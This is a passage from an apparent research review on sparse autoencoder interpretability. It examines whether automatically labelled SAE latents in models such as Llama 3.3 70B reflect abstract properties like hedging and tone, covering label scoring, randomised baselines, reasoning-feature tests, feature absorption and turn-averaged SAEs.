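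The inactive passages are also usually chosen at random, which makes them too easy to tell from the active ones. A latent that is active on the word "perhaps" and one that is active on hedging in general could both score highly with the label "hedging", because few random passages contain either. Paulo and colleagues suggest drawing harder examples from latents with similar decoder directions, and cite work in which many labels didn't distinguish such latents. A good score doesn't show that the model learned anything, either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) often found similar scores for trained models and models with random weights.

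Many labels have no published score, and cost may be one reason. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million latents costs $200, while scoring just 100,000 by detection costs $588.

### Wrong labels and duplicate labels

A latent that is simply active on the token "black" can get a label like "black holes" when the example passages are too similar. If the passages that activate it most strongly happen to be about astronomy, "black holes" is a reasonable guess.

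Paulo and colleagues found a similar error by labelling one latent twice. Given the passages with the highest values, the labelling model described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given passages from across the whole range of values, it wrote a clumsier label that covered buffers and cushions but also "buff", "buffs" and the name "Buffy". The second label scored 0.93 on detection and the first 0.74, which suggests that much of what the passages had in common was the letters "buff".

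Wider sampling doesn't always help, though. For another latent, the passages that activated it most strongly led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. Given passages from the whole activation range, the labelling model missed that pattern among the weaker examples and produced a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, little better than chance.

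A label may also mislead about why a latent is active, by describing a coincidence of spelling as a shared meaning. Jiang and colleagues list a well-scoring label (87.5%) for concepts related to "millions" or "military" across various languages. The two concepts have little to do with each other, but both words begin with "mil". The label is still useful for predicting where the latent is active.

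Labels for more abstract properties have other problems. In Goodfire's SAE, latents with labels about offensive content are often active on inoffensive text. People disagree about what is offensive, so some of these errors may be differences of opinion. But a latent that responded to insults, sexual topics or requests to break rules could be active on many harmless texts and still be labeled "offensive".

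In the same SAE, 537 latents have the same label, "Offensive request from the user", which accounts for nearly 1% of all the labels. Perhaps each latent responds to a different kind of offensive request and the labelling model missed the differences, or perhaps many of them respond to other things that often occur in offensive requests. Either way, anyone counting labels would count one property 537 times. Near-duplicate labels are harder to spot. When Jiang and colleagues searched for repetitive responses, the three most relevant latents all had labels about a model stuck in a repetitive loop, in slightly different words.

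### Checking labels against whole documents

A score measures how well the label predicts when the latent activates. Someone who wants to use the latent to search for hedged text needs to know how well its activation predicts hedging. The usual measures are *precision*, the share of texts activating the latent that have the labelled property, and *recall*, the share of texts with that property that activate the latent.

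Suppose a latent with the label "hedging" is active on 100 texts, of which 60 are hedged, and the collection contains 200 hedged texts in all. Precision is 60/100 = 0.6 and recall is 60/200 = 0.3. The *F1 score* combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.4

This is a poor result, but the label may be at fault. Suppose that 90 of the 100 texts contain a polite softener such as "I'm afraid", whether or not they hedge. "The museum is closed, I'm afraid", for example, is polite but commits the speaker fully. If 110 texts in the collection contain a softener, then with the label "polite softeners" the same latent has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.86.

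Jiang and colleagues used F1 to compare Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B with a similar one for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They took 1,000 texts from each of three sources: the Pile, which is a general collection of text, abstracts of biology papers, and responses by GPT-5 to chatbot prompts. For each source, they sampled 100 latents that were active in more than 10% of the texts. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify whether each text had the property described by the latent's label, and treated its answers as correct.

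They ran the test once with fresh labels, written from ten active and ten inactive texts from the same source, and once with Goodfire's existing labels. With fresh labels, the 70B model's latents had a clearly higher median F1 than the 8B model's on the GPT-5 responses, which most resemble the conversations used to train both SAEs. On biology abstracts and the Pile, the larger model made little difference. With the existing labels, each model's F1 scores had a similar spread across all three sources, and the spread was wider for the 8B model.

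Jiang and colleagues conclude that latents are fairly robust to a change of subject matter, and that raising F1 will take more fundamental changes to SAEs, not just a bigger reader model. This stability is encouraging for anyone who wants to use chat-based labels on other text, but it doesn't show that F1 is high, since F1 could be equally stable at 0.4 or 0.9.

Choosing frequently active latents also makes a high F1 easier to get. If 60% of texts have a property, a latent that is active on every text has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.75, even though it doesn't distinguish texts with the property from texts without it. The test also mixes latents of all kinds and gives no separate result for tone or hedging. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the judge and usually writes the fresh labels too, so if it applies an unusual standard for hedging, that could affect both the label and the judgment.

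### New passages that resemble the old ones

Low recall can come from a label that is too broad, or from a latent that fails to activate on text where it should. Tian and colleagues tried to isolate the second problem by testing latents without using labels. They gave a language model 15 short passages that activated a latent and had it write ten similar ones. They then measured the latent's *sensitivity*, the share of new passages that also activated it.

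Most latents did well, but some with excellent labels often failed to activate on text that should have activated them. In an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents tested had a label score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new passages does not explain these failures. Human raters found 79% of 62 passages that had failed to activate their latents indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that had activated them.

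Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. One known cause of missed text is *feature absorption*, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. If a dictionary has a latent for mathematics and another for algebra, training for sparsity rewards the SAE for leaving the mathematics latent inactive on algebra. A hedging latent could similarly be inactive on medical disclaimers because a more specific latent covers them.

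Labels would probably do worse on a test of abstract properties than they did here. Tian and colleagues kept only latents that were common and stayed active when the passages were cut to about 21 tokens. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 they had sampled, and they acknowledge that the filter may favour simple latents. It would probably remove a latent for sarcasm that needs a paragraph of context. The new passages also closely imitated the old ones, whereas a label like "hedging" covers ways of hedging that were in none of the examples.

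### Labels based on what a latent does

All these labels describe the text a model reads, but some latents are easier to describe by the text they cause the model to write. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, although the text that activates it follows no simple pattern. The label based on that text had a detection score of only 0.6.

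To score a label of this second kind, they generate text with and without an intervention on the latent, and ask how much more likely the label seems to a scoring model after it has read the altered text:

S = E[ log p(z | altered text) ] − E[ log p(z | ordinary text) ]

Here z is the label and E is an average over prompts. Interventions are compared only at equal strength, because a strong enough push can make a model repeat one phrase endlessly, and that effect is very easy to label. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this measure, so some latents that seem meaningless when judged by their inputs have a clear effect on the output.

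A latent that makes a model hedge might therefore have a label that doesn't mention hedging. If the latent is active just before the model answers a difficult medical question, a labelling model that is given only the inputs could reasonably label it "questions about symptoms". A label of either kind is a hypothesis that a language model generated from a few examples, and it may not fit other texts.

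## How many labels are abstract, and would an untrained model yield them too?

Goodfire's SAE has 61,521 labels, so "many" could name abstract properties even if only 1% of them (about 615) did. That would be plenty for searching transcripts by tone, but it would hardly suggest that tone and style take up much of the model's activations. The share of abstract labels matters more than the number, and it should be compared with the share from an SAE trained on a network with random weights. If the two shares were the same, the labels would reflect the text or the labelling model's biases rather than anything Llama had learned.

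Also, 4,015 latents have no label. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because Goodfire removed many harmful features. If so, latents for threats or contempt are more likely to lack one than latents for punctuation, and a count of labels would undercount latents for hostile tones.

### Sorting latents into types

In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) report a relevant count for a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B. To check whether GPT-4o could stand in for human judges of SAE latents, they showed GPT-4o and people examples of text that activated each of 100 latents, and asked what kind of thing activated it.

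| What activates the latent | Humans | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One word or its close variants, such as "run" and "running" | 31% | 33% |
| One concept in different words, such as "backed" and "endorsed" | 42% | 38% |
| A role in context, such as contrast, explanation or emphasis | 8% | 6% |
| Punctuation, numbers, function words, fragments or noise | 19% | 23% |

Abstract properties fit best under "a role in context", but only loosely. Contrast and explanation are closer to reasoning style than to tone. A latent for polite hedging could also be classed as one concept in different words, since "I'm afraid" and "you may want to" have similar functions. The share of abstract latents could therefore be below 6% or well above 8%.

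The sample is also small, so eight latents out of 100 are compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 4% to 15%. For these types, Zeng and colleagues compare only the totals, so the six latents that GPT-4o chose may not be among the eight that the humans chose. If 6% to 8% of Goodfire's labels were abstract too, that would be about 3,700 to 4,900 labels, but there is little reason to expect the same share. Zeng and colleagues trained their SAEs on web pages, whereas Goodfire used chatbot conversations, which probably contain more apology, encouragement and polite refusal.

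Researchers can also sort latents without asking anyone to judge them. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite sentences by replacing the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with unrelated ones, while keeping the grammar, function words and punctuation. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" becomes "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They made five new versions of each sentence and classed the latents that stayed active across all the versions as "structural" and the rest as "semantic".

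This resembles the distinction between how a text is written and what it is about, but it would put hedging words in both groups. "Perhaps" is an adverb, so the language model should replace it, and a latent that depends on it would count as semantic. "Might" is an auxiliary verb and would probably be kept, so a latent that depends on it would count as structural. A latent that is active only on the word "But" also counts as structural, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as noise. They wanted to see which latents carry over from a small model to a larger one, and they plot the two groups as densities, so their results don't show what share of latents are abstract either.

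### Latents that are active much of the time

A sarcastic review is usually sarcastic for more than a word or two, so a latent for sarcasm might be active on long stretches of text. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They call these latents "dense", which has nothing to do with dense embeddings. They describe six classes:

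- latents that track position in a sentence, paragraph or text
- latents that follow the main idea of the current passage
- latents that affect how spread out the model's next-token predictions are
- latents that promote or suppress tokens starting with a particular letter
- latents that depend on a word's part of speech
- latents that capture the directions in which activations vary most.

None of these classes is a tone or a style. The best candidates are the latents that follow the main idea, which Sun and colleagues call context-binding. They are active on long runs of tokens, often come in opposite pairs, and seem to represent a concept that changes from text to text. They might represent a general property that is hard to put into words, such as a shift of tone, but in one example a pair switched when the text moved from facts about a casino to the search for a buyer, which seems to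 be a change of topic rather than tone.

Sun and colleagues tested this by steering the model towards one latent or the other while it continued a text. A language model then judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs that responded best, the judge was undecided in only 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A general property such as irony should have been recognisable in both sets of examples. The latents seem to track whichever topic is current, so an abstract label for one would probably be wrong. Sun and colleagues say, however, that it is difficult to rule out a general property that nobody can interpret.

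Gemma may still have latents for tone, even though none of these six classes is about tone. Politeness may show in only a few tokens of an answer, so a latent for it could easily be active on less than 10% of tokens.

### Latents that dense embeddings cannot predict

Jiang and colleagues ran an experiment in an appendix that might seem to separate abstract latents from the others. Dense embeddings mostly capture topic, so a latent that they can't predict might be about something else. For 10,000 chatbot responses, Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a response's dense embedding whether each latent was active anywhere in the response. They measured success with

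NAP = (AP − f) / (1 − f)

where AP is average precision, which is high if the classifier ranks the responses that activate the latent above the rest, and f is the share of responses that activate it. A random ranking has an average precision of about f, so the measure is 0 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect ranking. For a latent active in 10% of responses, an average precision of 0.55 gives (0.55 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.5.

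Dense embeddings predicted some latents much better than others, even among latents that were active about equally often. Jiang and colleagues relabelled a sample of 20 latents from the most and least predictable tenths, and the two groups' labels scored similarly, so incoherence alone does not explain the difference.

But the unpredictable latents were not especially abstract. Their labels include references to web addresses, command-line arguments, colours in programming and the word "the". Some of the most predictable latents have labels about introducing a contrasting idea or a hypothetical scenario, which are closer to reasoning style. Jiang and colleagues had expected generic latents, such as those for grammar, to be hard to predict. They expected the same of very specific latents, because a single active token has little effect on a vector for the whole text. A tone sustained through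 a whole response might be easier to predict than either kind.

The appendix prints 29 of these labels, and none names a tone, a register or a degree of commitment. That is mildly surprising if abstract labels are common, but the 29 are weak evidence about the dictionary as a whole because they come from the extremes of predictability and all have label scores above 70%.

Elsewhere in the paper, Jiang and colleagues do have a language model separate labels related to "a specific concept, topic, object or style" from labels for generic formatting and grammar. This is enough to remove uninteresting latents before looking for correlations in a dataset, but it can't be used to count abstract labels, because the first group includes both abstract properties such as sarcasm and topics such as baseball.

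### What would change the count

Even with a clear definition of "abstract", counting labels overstates the number of abstract properties, because some labels are duplicates, as with the 537 latents for offensive requests, and some belong to pairs of opposite latents. Sun and colleagues found that most latents active on more than 30% of tokens have a partner pointing in nearly the opposite direction.

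A property can also be spread over many latents, none of which has a label that names it. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in an SAE for Llama 3 8B. Linear classifiers could recover most of these categories well from the latents, and memorising words did not explain the result. But no category matched a single latent. For each category, they ranked the latents by how much they helped the classifier, then counted how many of the top latents were needed for 95% of the category's tokens to activate at least one. These groups of latents varied a lot in size and partly overlapped. Hedging could be like this too, with separate latents for "I think", "as far as I know" and "don't quote me on this". A search of the labels for "hedging" would then miss it, although a classifier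 using all these latents might detect it well.

Dictionary size also matters. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their work with SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the smaller one, with about 16,000 latents, had no label containing "Croatian" or "Slavic", and they could not use it to find a correlation they had planted in Croatian texts. With an SAE four times the size, they recovered some of the planted correlations. A style as rare as judicial understatement may also need a large dictionary to get its own latent. But a larger dictionary can also split a common style into several latents, so increasing the size could raise or lower the share of abstract labels.

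The share of abstract labels probably depends on the layer too. Sun and colleagues studied latents that are active much of the time. In the early layers, these mostly represented structural signals such as position. Those in the middle layers represented more meaning, and those at the end represented signals about the next token. Goodfire's SAE covers only one layer. Training the same SAE again could also change the result, judging by the title of a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, which Chen and colleagues cite among the known limitations of SAEs. If a second training run produced no latent for polite hedging, the label from the first run would be weaker evidence that the property is linearly encoded, though it still might be.

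A sound count would start with a random sample of latents and a written definition that separates tone, hedging, register and reasoning style from topic, grammar and single words. At least two people would classify each latent from text that activates it weakly as well as strongly, without seeing its existing label, and would report how often they agreed. With 1,000 latents and a true share of 7%, the margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 5 points for a sample of 100. The raters would then merge latents that are active on the same texts, and report the number of distinct properties as well as the number of latents. Repeating the count with another training run, layer and labelling model would show how much the result depends on those choices.

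### SAEs trained on randomised models

Showing that the abstract labels reflect something the model learned would also require the same count from an untrained model, as a baseline. Heap and colleagues have built most of what this comparison needs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on several layers of each model, using 100 million tokens of web text, and did the same for four altered versions.

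| Version | What Heap and colleagues changed |
|---|---|
| Fully randomised | Replaced all weights with random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Randomised except embeddings | Did the same, but kept the trained vectors that represent each token at the input and output |
| Step 0 | Used the model as it was before any training |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights, but fed in fresh random noise for every token |

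The noise control gives a word a different input vector each time it appears, so the vector doesn't identify the word. The other versions give each word the same vector every time, even if that vector is random.

For every SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents, had a version of Llama 3.1 70B label them, and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was larger in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that label scores distinguished trained from random single-layer transformers. The gap narrowed as the models grew. Llama 3.3 70B is about ten times the size of the largest Pythia model tested, so label scores may well not distinguish it from a randomised copy.

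It may seem odd that a random network has latents anyone can label. Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations, and leave open which matters more. One is that random networks preserve structure that was already in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and the columns of D are their directions. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the output is

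Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the list z is the same, so there is still sparse structure for an SAE to find. In a language model, the simplest such list records which token is present. The other explanation is that random networks make their inputs look sparser than they were. In experiments with small random networks, SAEs needed less activity to rebuild the networks' outputs than their inputs, even when the inputs were plain noise.

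A latent from a random network can also get an abstract-sounding label. In one fully randomised model, a latent was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The labelling model gave it the label "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Another latent, active on "Christian" in "Hans Christian Anderson", got a label about nouns with strong connotations, often related to religion or technology.

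The same could easily happen with hedging. A randomised model gives "perhaps" a consistent vector, so an SAE could learn a latent for that word. A labelling model would reasonably call the latent "expressions of uncertainty", and the label would probably score well. So an SAE trained on an untrained network could yield plausible labels for hedging, apology and enthusiasm, each based on a single word.

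### Activity spread over many tokens

Heap and colleagues expected trained models to have more abstract latents all the same, and looked for a measure that would show it. They took the passages that activate a latent most strongly and worked out what share p of its total activation fell on each distinct token t. The *token entropy* of the latent is

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

With logarithms to base 2, a latent active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0. If 90% of a latent's activation falls on "perhaps" and 10% on "maybe", its entropy is about 0.47. A latent whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

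In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, so latents in later layers depended less on single tokens. In the randomised models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone is weak evidence that a latent is abstract. A latent that responds to nothing in particular also activates across many tokens.

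In the randomised versions of the largest model, latents that were active on a wider range of tokens, and so had higher entropy, tended to have labels that scored worse. The trained model also had high-entropy latents whose labels scored well, because their activity still followed a pattern that a label could capture. A latent that was active on hedging in many different phrasings would belong in this group. The finding comes from samples of 100 latents per layer in one model, but it is good evidence that training produces latents that do more than detect particular words.

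A latent with high entropy is not necessarily abstract in the sense that matters here. A latent for economics would be active on "inflation", "tariff" and "wages", so it would have high entropy even though it is entirely about topic. Heap and colleagues say that entropy does not directly measure abstractness, and they call for better measures. Entropy can also miss abstract properties. Jiang and colleagues mention a latent, found by Kantamneni and colleagues, that helped to distinguish human writing from AI writing and was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Its entropy would be low, yet it may have responded to the style of the sentences that the punctuation ended, though Jiang and colleagues warn that it may have picked up an accident of the dataset.

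High label scores are therefore poor evidence that a model learned the concepts its labels name, but Heap and colleagues do not rule out that SAEs find learned features in trained models. They discuss an earlier study of chess, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because a word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so the text itself already contains sparse, interpretable features. A useful chess concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others at once, need not be rare and isn't visible in any single move. Sarcasm seems more like the fork, because it depends on how words relate to their context. If so, a random network is unlikely to produce a good sarcasm latent, and finding one in a trained model would be stronger evidence of learning than finding one for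 "perhaps".

### Comparing abstract labels directly

Heap and colleagues compared label scores and entropy, but not the share of labels that are abstract. To compare that share directly, one would randomise Llama 3.3 70B, train an SAE on the same layer with the same conversations, and label its latents with the same prompt. Judges would then classify a mixture of labels from both SAEs as abstract or not, without knowing which SAE each label came from. If 7% of the trained model's labels were abstract and 6% of the randomised model's, the original observation would be almost no evidence of what Llama learned. A result of 7% against 1% would be much better evidence, provided the labels were also accurate.

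The strictest untrained control would keep the trained token embeddings, as one of the Pythia versions did. Those embeddings already place words with similar uses close together, so an SAE might group "perhaps" with "maybe" even if the later layers were untrained. Abstract labels that appeared only in the fully trained model would have to come from what its later layers do with context.

Another check would keep the trained model but replace the SAE's dictionary with random directions. If the labelling model also labelled some of those directions "polite" or "tentative", some of the abstract labels would come from its tendency to give such labels rather than from the SAE.

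A latent that also appears in a randomised model can still be an accurate linear readout of a property, because a random network can preserve enough information about the text. But the randomised Pythia models predict text very badly, so they can hardly be using information about hedging for anything.

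## Do the latents follow the property or the words that accompany it?

Training seems to produce latents that respond to more than a single word, but a latent that activates on "perhaps", "might" and "as far as I know" could be tracking hedging or just a short list of phrases. The study that comes closest to settling this for an abstract property is about reasoning, not hedging or tone. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took latents that a common method would identify as "reasoning features" and tried to activate them with text that contains no reasoning.

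### Choosing the candidates

Ma and colleagues compared passages of written-out reasoning with passages of general text from the Pile, using 1,000 texts of each kind and cutting them to 64 tokens. They took each latent's highest value in each passage, then ranked the latents by *Cohen's d*:

d = (mean on reasoning − mean on other text) / s

Here s is the standard deviation pooled over the two groups. For example, a latent that averages 6 on reasoning and 4 on other text, with a standard deviation of 2.5, has a d of 0.8. The 100 latents with the highest d became the candidates. In the main experiments their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text fairly well.

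This method is weak because the two kinds of text it compares differ in much more than reasoning. Ma and colleagues used two reasoning datasets, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions. A latent for reasoning itself should rank highly on both, but in the Gemma 3 models the top-100 lists for the two datasets shared only 11 to 32 latents.

### Inserting a few tokens

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning passages. They inserted a few of these tokens into 500 passages of ordinary text. In the simplest versions, they put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the passage, or replaced existing words with them. Other versions used sequences of two or three tokens, or added the words that usually come before a token.

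They compared the altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, again using Cohen's d, and classified each latent by the version with the largest effect. A latent is "token-driven" if d is at least 0.8, "partially token-driven" from 0.5 and "weakly token-driven" from 0.2, provided the difference is statistically significant. The rest are "context-dependent". If the values follow bell curves of equal width, an altered passage has a higher value than an unaltered one about 71% of the time when d is 0.8, but only 56% of the time when d is 0.2, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

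| Model | Large effect (d ≥ 0.8) | Any effect (d ≥ 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23–54% | 45–83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39–66% | 72–90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 25–46% | 59–77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1–2% | 43–56% |

The ranges cover different layers and the two reasoning datasets. Ma and colleagues summarise their 22 configurations by saying that inserting a few tokens activates 45% to 90% of candidates, a range that comes from the first three models and includes weak effects. Adding the other models and two other ways of ranking candidates widens the range to 43% to 96%. If only large effects count, the range is 1% to 66%, and the Gemma 2 models have hardly any token-driven candidates. So a few words account for many "reasoning features", but how many depends heavily on the model and its SAE.

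The insertions can have a clear effect without raising a latent's activation to the level it reaches on real reasoning. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, they raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, almost the 558 reached on real reasoning, but the median rose only from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the 144 reached on reasoning. The baseline was unaltered text, not text with three random tokens inserted, so part of the effect may come from the disruption rather than from those particular words.

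### Searching for counterexamples

The context-dependent candidates are more interesting because they could be following reasoning itself. Ma and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro examples of text that activated each of these latents, with activation values for individual tokens, and had it guess which pattern the latent responds to. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample: non-reasoning text that should activate the latent if the guess was right, and paraphrases of real reasoning that kept the meaning but avoided the pattern.

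A passage without reasoning counted if it raised the latent above half its highest value on the reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted if the latent stayed below 5% of that value. Gemini wrote five of each per round and had up to ten rounds to find three of each that counted.

None of the 248 latents examined in the main experiments passed, nor did any of the 117 examined in the three additional models. One latent responded to the words "First, I need to", both when the writer was planning an answer and when the text was about coring an apple. Another responded to words such as "separately" and "individually", and was active on a passage about wrapping plates for a move but not on a paraphrased explanation of how to multiply large numbers.

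Some of the counterexamples are less convincing. A passage about a bookshelf that is meant to contain no reasoning includes "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece", which sounds a lot like reasoning. Some paraphrases also lose what they should have kept. In one original, the writer explains how they chose which advances in AI to discuss, but the paraphrase just reports that generative AI is advancing rapidly.

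The standard is also very strict. A few counterexamples show that a latent doesn't track reasoning perfectly, but it could still track it with 95% accuracy on ordinary text, which would satisfy a definition of linear encoding with a tolerance of 0.05. A thorough search might find counterexamples for a good linear probe too, and running the same search on one would show how much of the failure is specific to SAEs.

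Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with each of the top three candidate latents from one layer. Accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The directions evidently affect what the model writes, but adding twice a latent's highest value may just disrupt the model. Ma and colleagues don't regard steering as a reliable test of whether a latent represents reasoning.

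The main limit on applying Ma and colleagues' results to the labels in Goodfire's SAE is that they selected latents that separated two collections of text, not latents whose labels named an abstract property. Their results make it unsafe to assume that "polite hedging" describes more than a set of phrases, but they did not test that latent or any like it. Their results also don't rule out that reasoning is spread over many latents, or that some latents respond partly to cues and partly to reasoning.

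### Why a sparsity penalty favours cues

Ma and colleagues support the experiments with a theorem. They treat the activation for a piece of reasoning as the sum of two parts:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The first part is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always points in the same direction v₁. The second is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, such as the phrasing and the order of the steps. It is a random vector g spread over k − 1 other directions. The code z for this activation minimises

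‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

where the columns of W are the k directions, all at right angles. The solution is to take the activation's component along each direction and move it towards zero by λ/2, stopping at zero.

Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4, so each component shrinks by 0.2, or to zero if it is smaller than that. The cue's component falls from 1 to 0.8. If the other part has the same length but is spread evenly over 100 directions, its component along each is only 0.1, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. All 100 components become zero, so the code keeps most of the cue and none of the other part.

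When the spread is random instead of even, a few components are large enough to survive. The theorem says that their expected total energy (the sum of their squares) is at most

b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / 2b

In the example, u is 2, so at most about 5% of the energy remains. With 400 directions, u is 4 and the limit is below 0.01%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the k largest latents.

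The theorem describes an idealised decoder that already has the right directions, whereas a real SAE has to learn them. It also assumes that the random part g averages to zero, so apart from the cue there is no direction along which reasoning reliably scores higher than other text. The behaviour therefore has no linear encoding of its own. If hedged texts did share a direction regardless of their wording, the penalty would preserve that direction as it does the cue, unless the direction were weak. The theorem explains how a cue detector could get an abstract label, but it gives no reason to think that an SAE would overlook a strong linear encoding of hedging.

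An SAE can still fail to produce a clean hedging latent for other reasons. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that a search could fail because of the chosen activations, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data or the way the SAE encodes its input. Researchers have studied two such failures closely.

### When a specific latent takes over

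Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied an easily checked property, the first letter of a word. In an SAE for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, they found a latent active on most tokens starting with S. It is inactive on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe classifies it correctly.

A separate latent for the word "short" is active instead. Its decoder direction includes a small component of the "starts with S" direction, and it activates strongly enough to supply about as much of that direction as the general latent normally would. This replacement of a general latent by a specific one for a particular word is called absorption. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" latent, the model became much less likely to name S as the first letter. Switching it off had no significant effect if they first removed its "starts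 with S" component.

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles. With a separate latent for each, both must be active on the word "short", and the penalty is 2λ. If the "short" latent's decoder instead points along the sum of the two directions, which has length √2, that latent alone can reconstruct the same activation with a penalty of about 1.41λ. The same reduction is possible whenever one property always comes with another. In a simulation with four features, Chanin and colleagues saw absorption when one feature occurred only alongside another, but not when all four occurred independently. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and none of the SAEs identified first letters as well as linear probes did.

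People who use the word "perhaps" are nearly always hedging. An SAE with one latent for "perhaps" and another for hedging might therefore leave the hedging latent inactive on "perhaps", where a cue detector would activate. A researcher who checked only sentences with "perhaps" would conclude that the latent was unrelated to hedging. A linear probe could still read the hedging direction from the activations.

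### When one latent covers two properties

Narrow SAEs have a different problem, which is that they merge correlated features. This happens when an SAE has a latent for one property but no room for another that tends to occur with it. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this "feature hedging", a term unrelated to hedging in language.

Suppose an SAE has a latent for hedging but none for politeness, and that a fifth of hedged sentences and no unhedged ones are polite. Let polite sentences measure 1 along the politeness direction and all others 0. If the hedging latent adds nothing in that direction, the average squared error over hedged sentences is 0.2. If it always adds 0.2, the error falls to (0.2 × 0.8²) + (0.8 × 0.2²) = 0.16. Training the SAE to reconstruct activations therefore mixes some politeness into the hedging latent. Chanin and colleagues simulated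 cases like this and found the second property in the encoder too, so the mixing also affects when the latent is active.

Wider SAEs have more absorption but less merging. In experiments on Gemma 2 2B, merging fell sharply with width but was still present in SAEs with 65,536 latents. Goodfire's SAE has the same number of latents for a much larger model, so it may well merge some properties. A latent labeled "polite hedging" could represent a single property in Llama, or it could mix politeness and hedging, in which case the label would still be accurate.

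### Training on more than one token

Ordinary SAEs reconstruct activations one token at a time, so their training favors latents that represent individual words. Suppose a cheerful tone adds 0.5 along one direction at each of an answer's 100 tokens, while the word "perhaps" adds 5 along another direction at one token. At that token, the word contributes ten times as much as the tone. Averaged over the whole answer, the tone still contributes 0.5, but the word only 0.05.

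Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained SAEs on activations averaged over a person's or chatbot's turn in a conversation. For an excitable sentence comparing the brain to a firework show, their SAE activated a latent labeled "Enthusiastic, engaging explanations of technical and factual topics". The closest latent in an ordinary SAE had a label about energetic first-person speech by a character. For a wrong answer to a number puzzle, the turn-averaged SAE activated a latent for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the ordinary SAE had no active latent about errors.

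These examples are encouraging, but Der and colleagues picked them by hand to illustrate the contrast. The examples also don't rule out that the latents respond to cues that accompany the property. An "enthusiastic" latent could rely on exclamation marks, and a latent for wrong answers to puzzles about digits could be detecting the puzzles, if the model usually gets them wrong.

A different approach is to reward consistency between neighbouring tokens. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) did this for a fifth of the latents. Probes using the resulting SAEs were better at identifying the subject of an exam question and at telling which question a token came from. The paper did not test tone, and the method does not obviously favour tone over topic, which is also consistent from one token to the next. But *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that,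 even with ordinary SAEs, the signal along a latent's direction continues after the tokens that activate the latent, so a tone might be readable in parts of a text where its latent is inactive.

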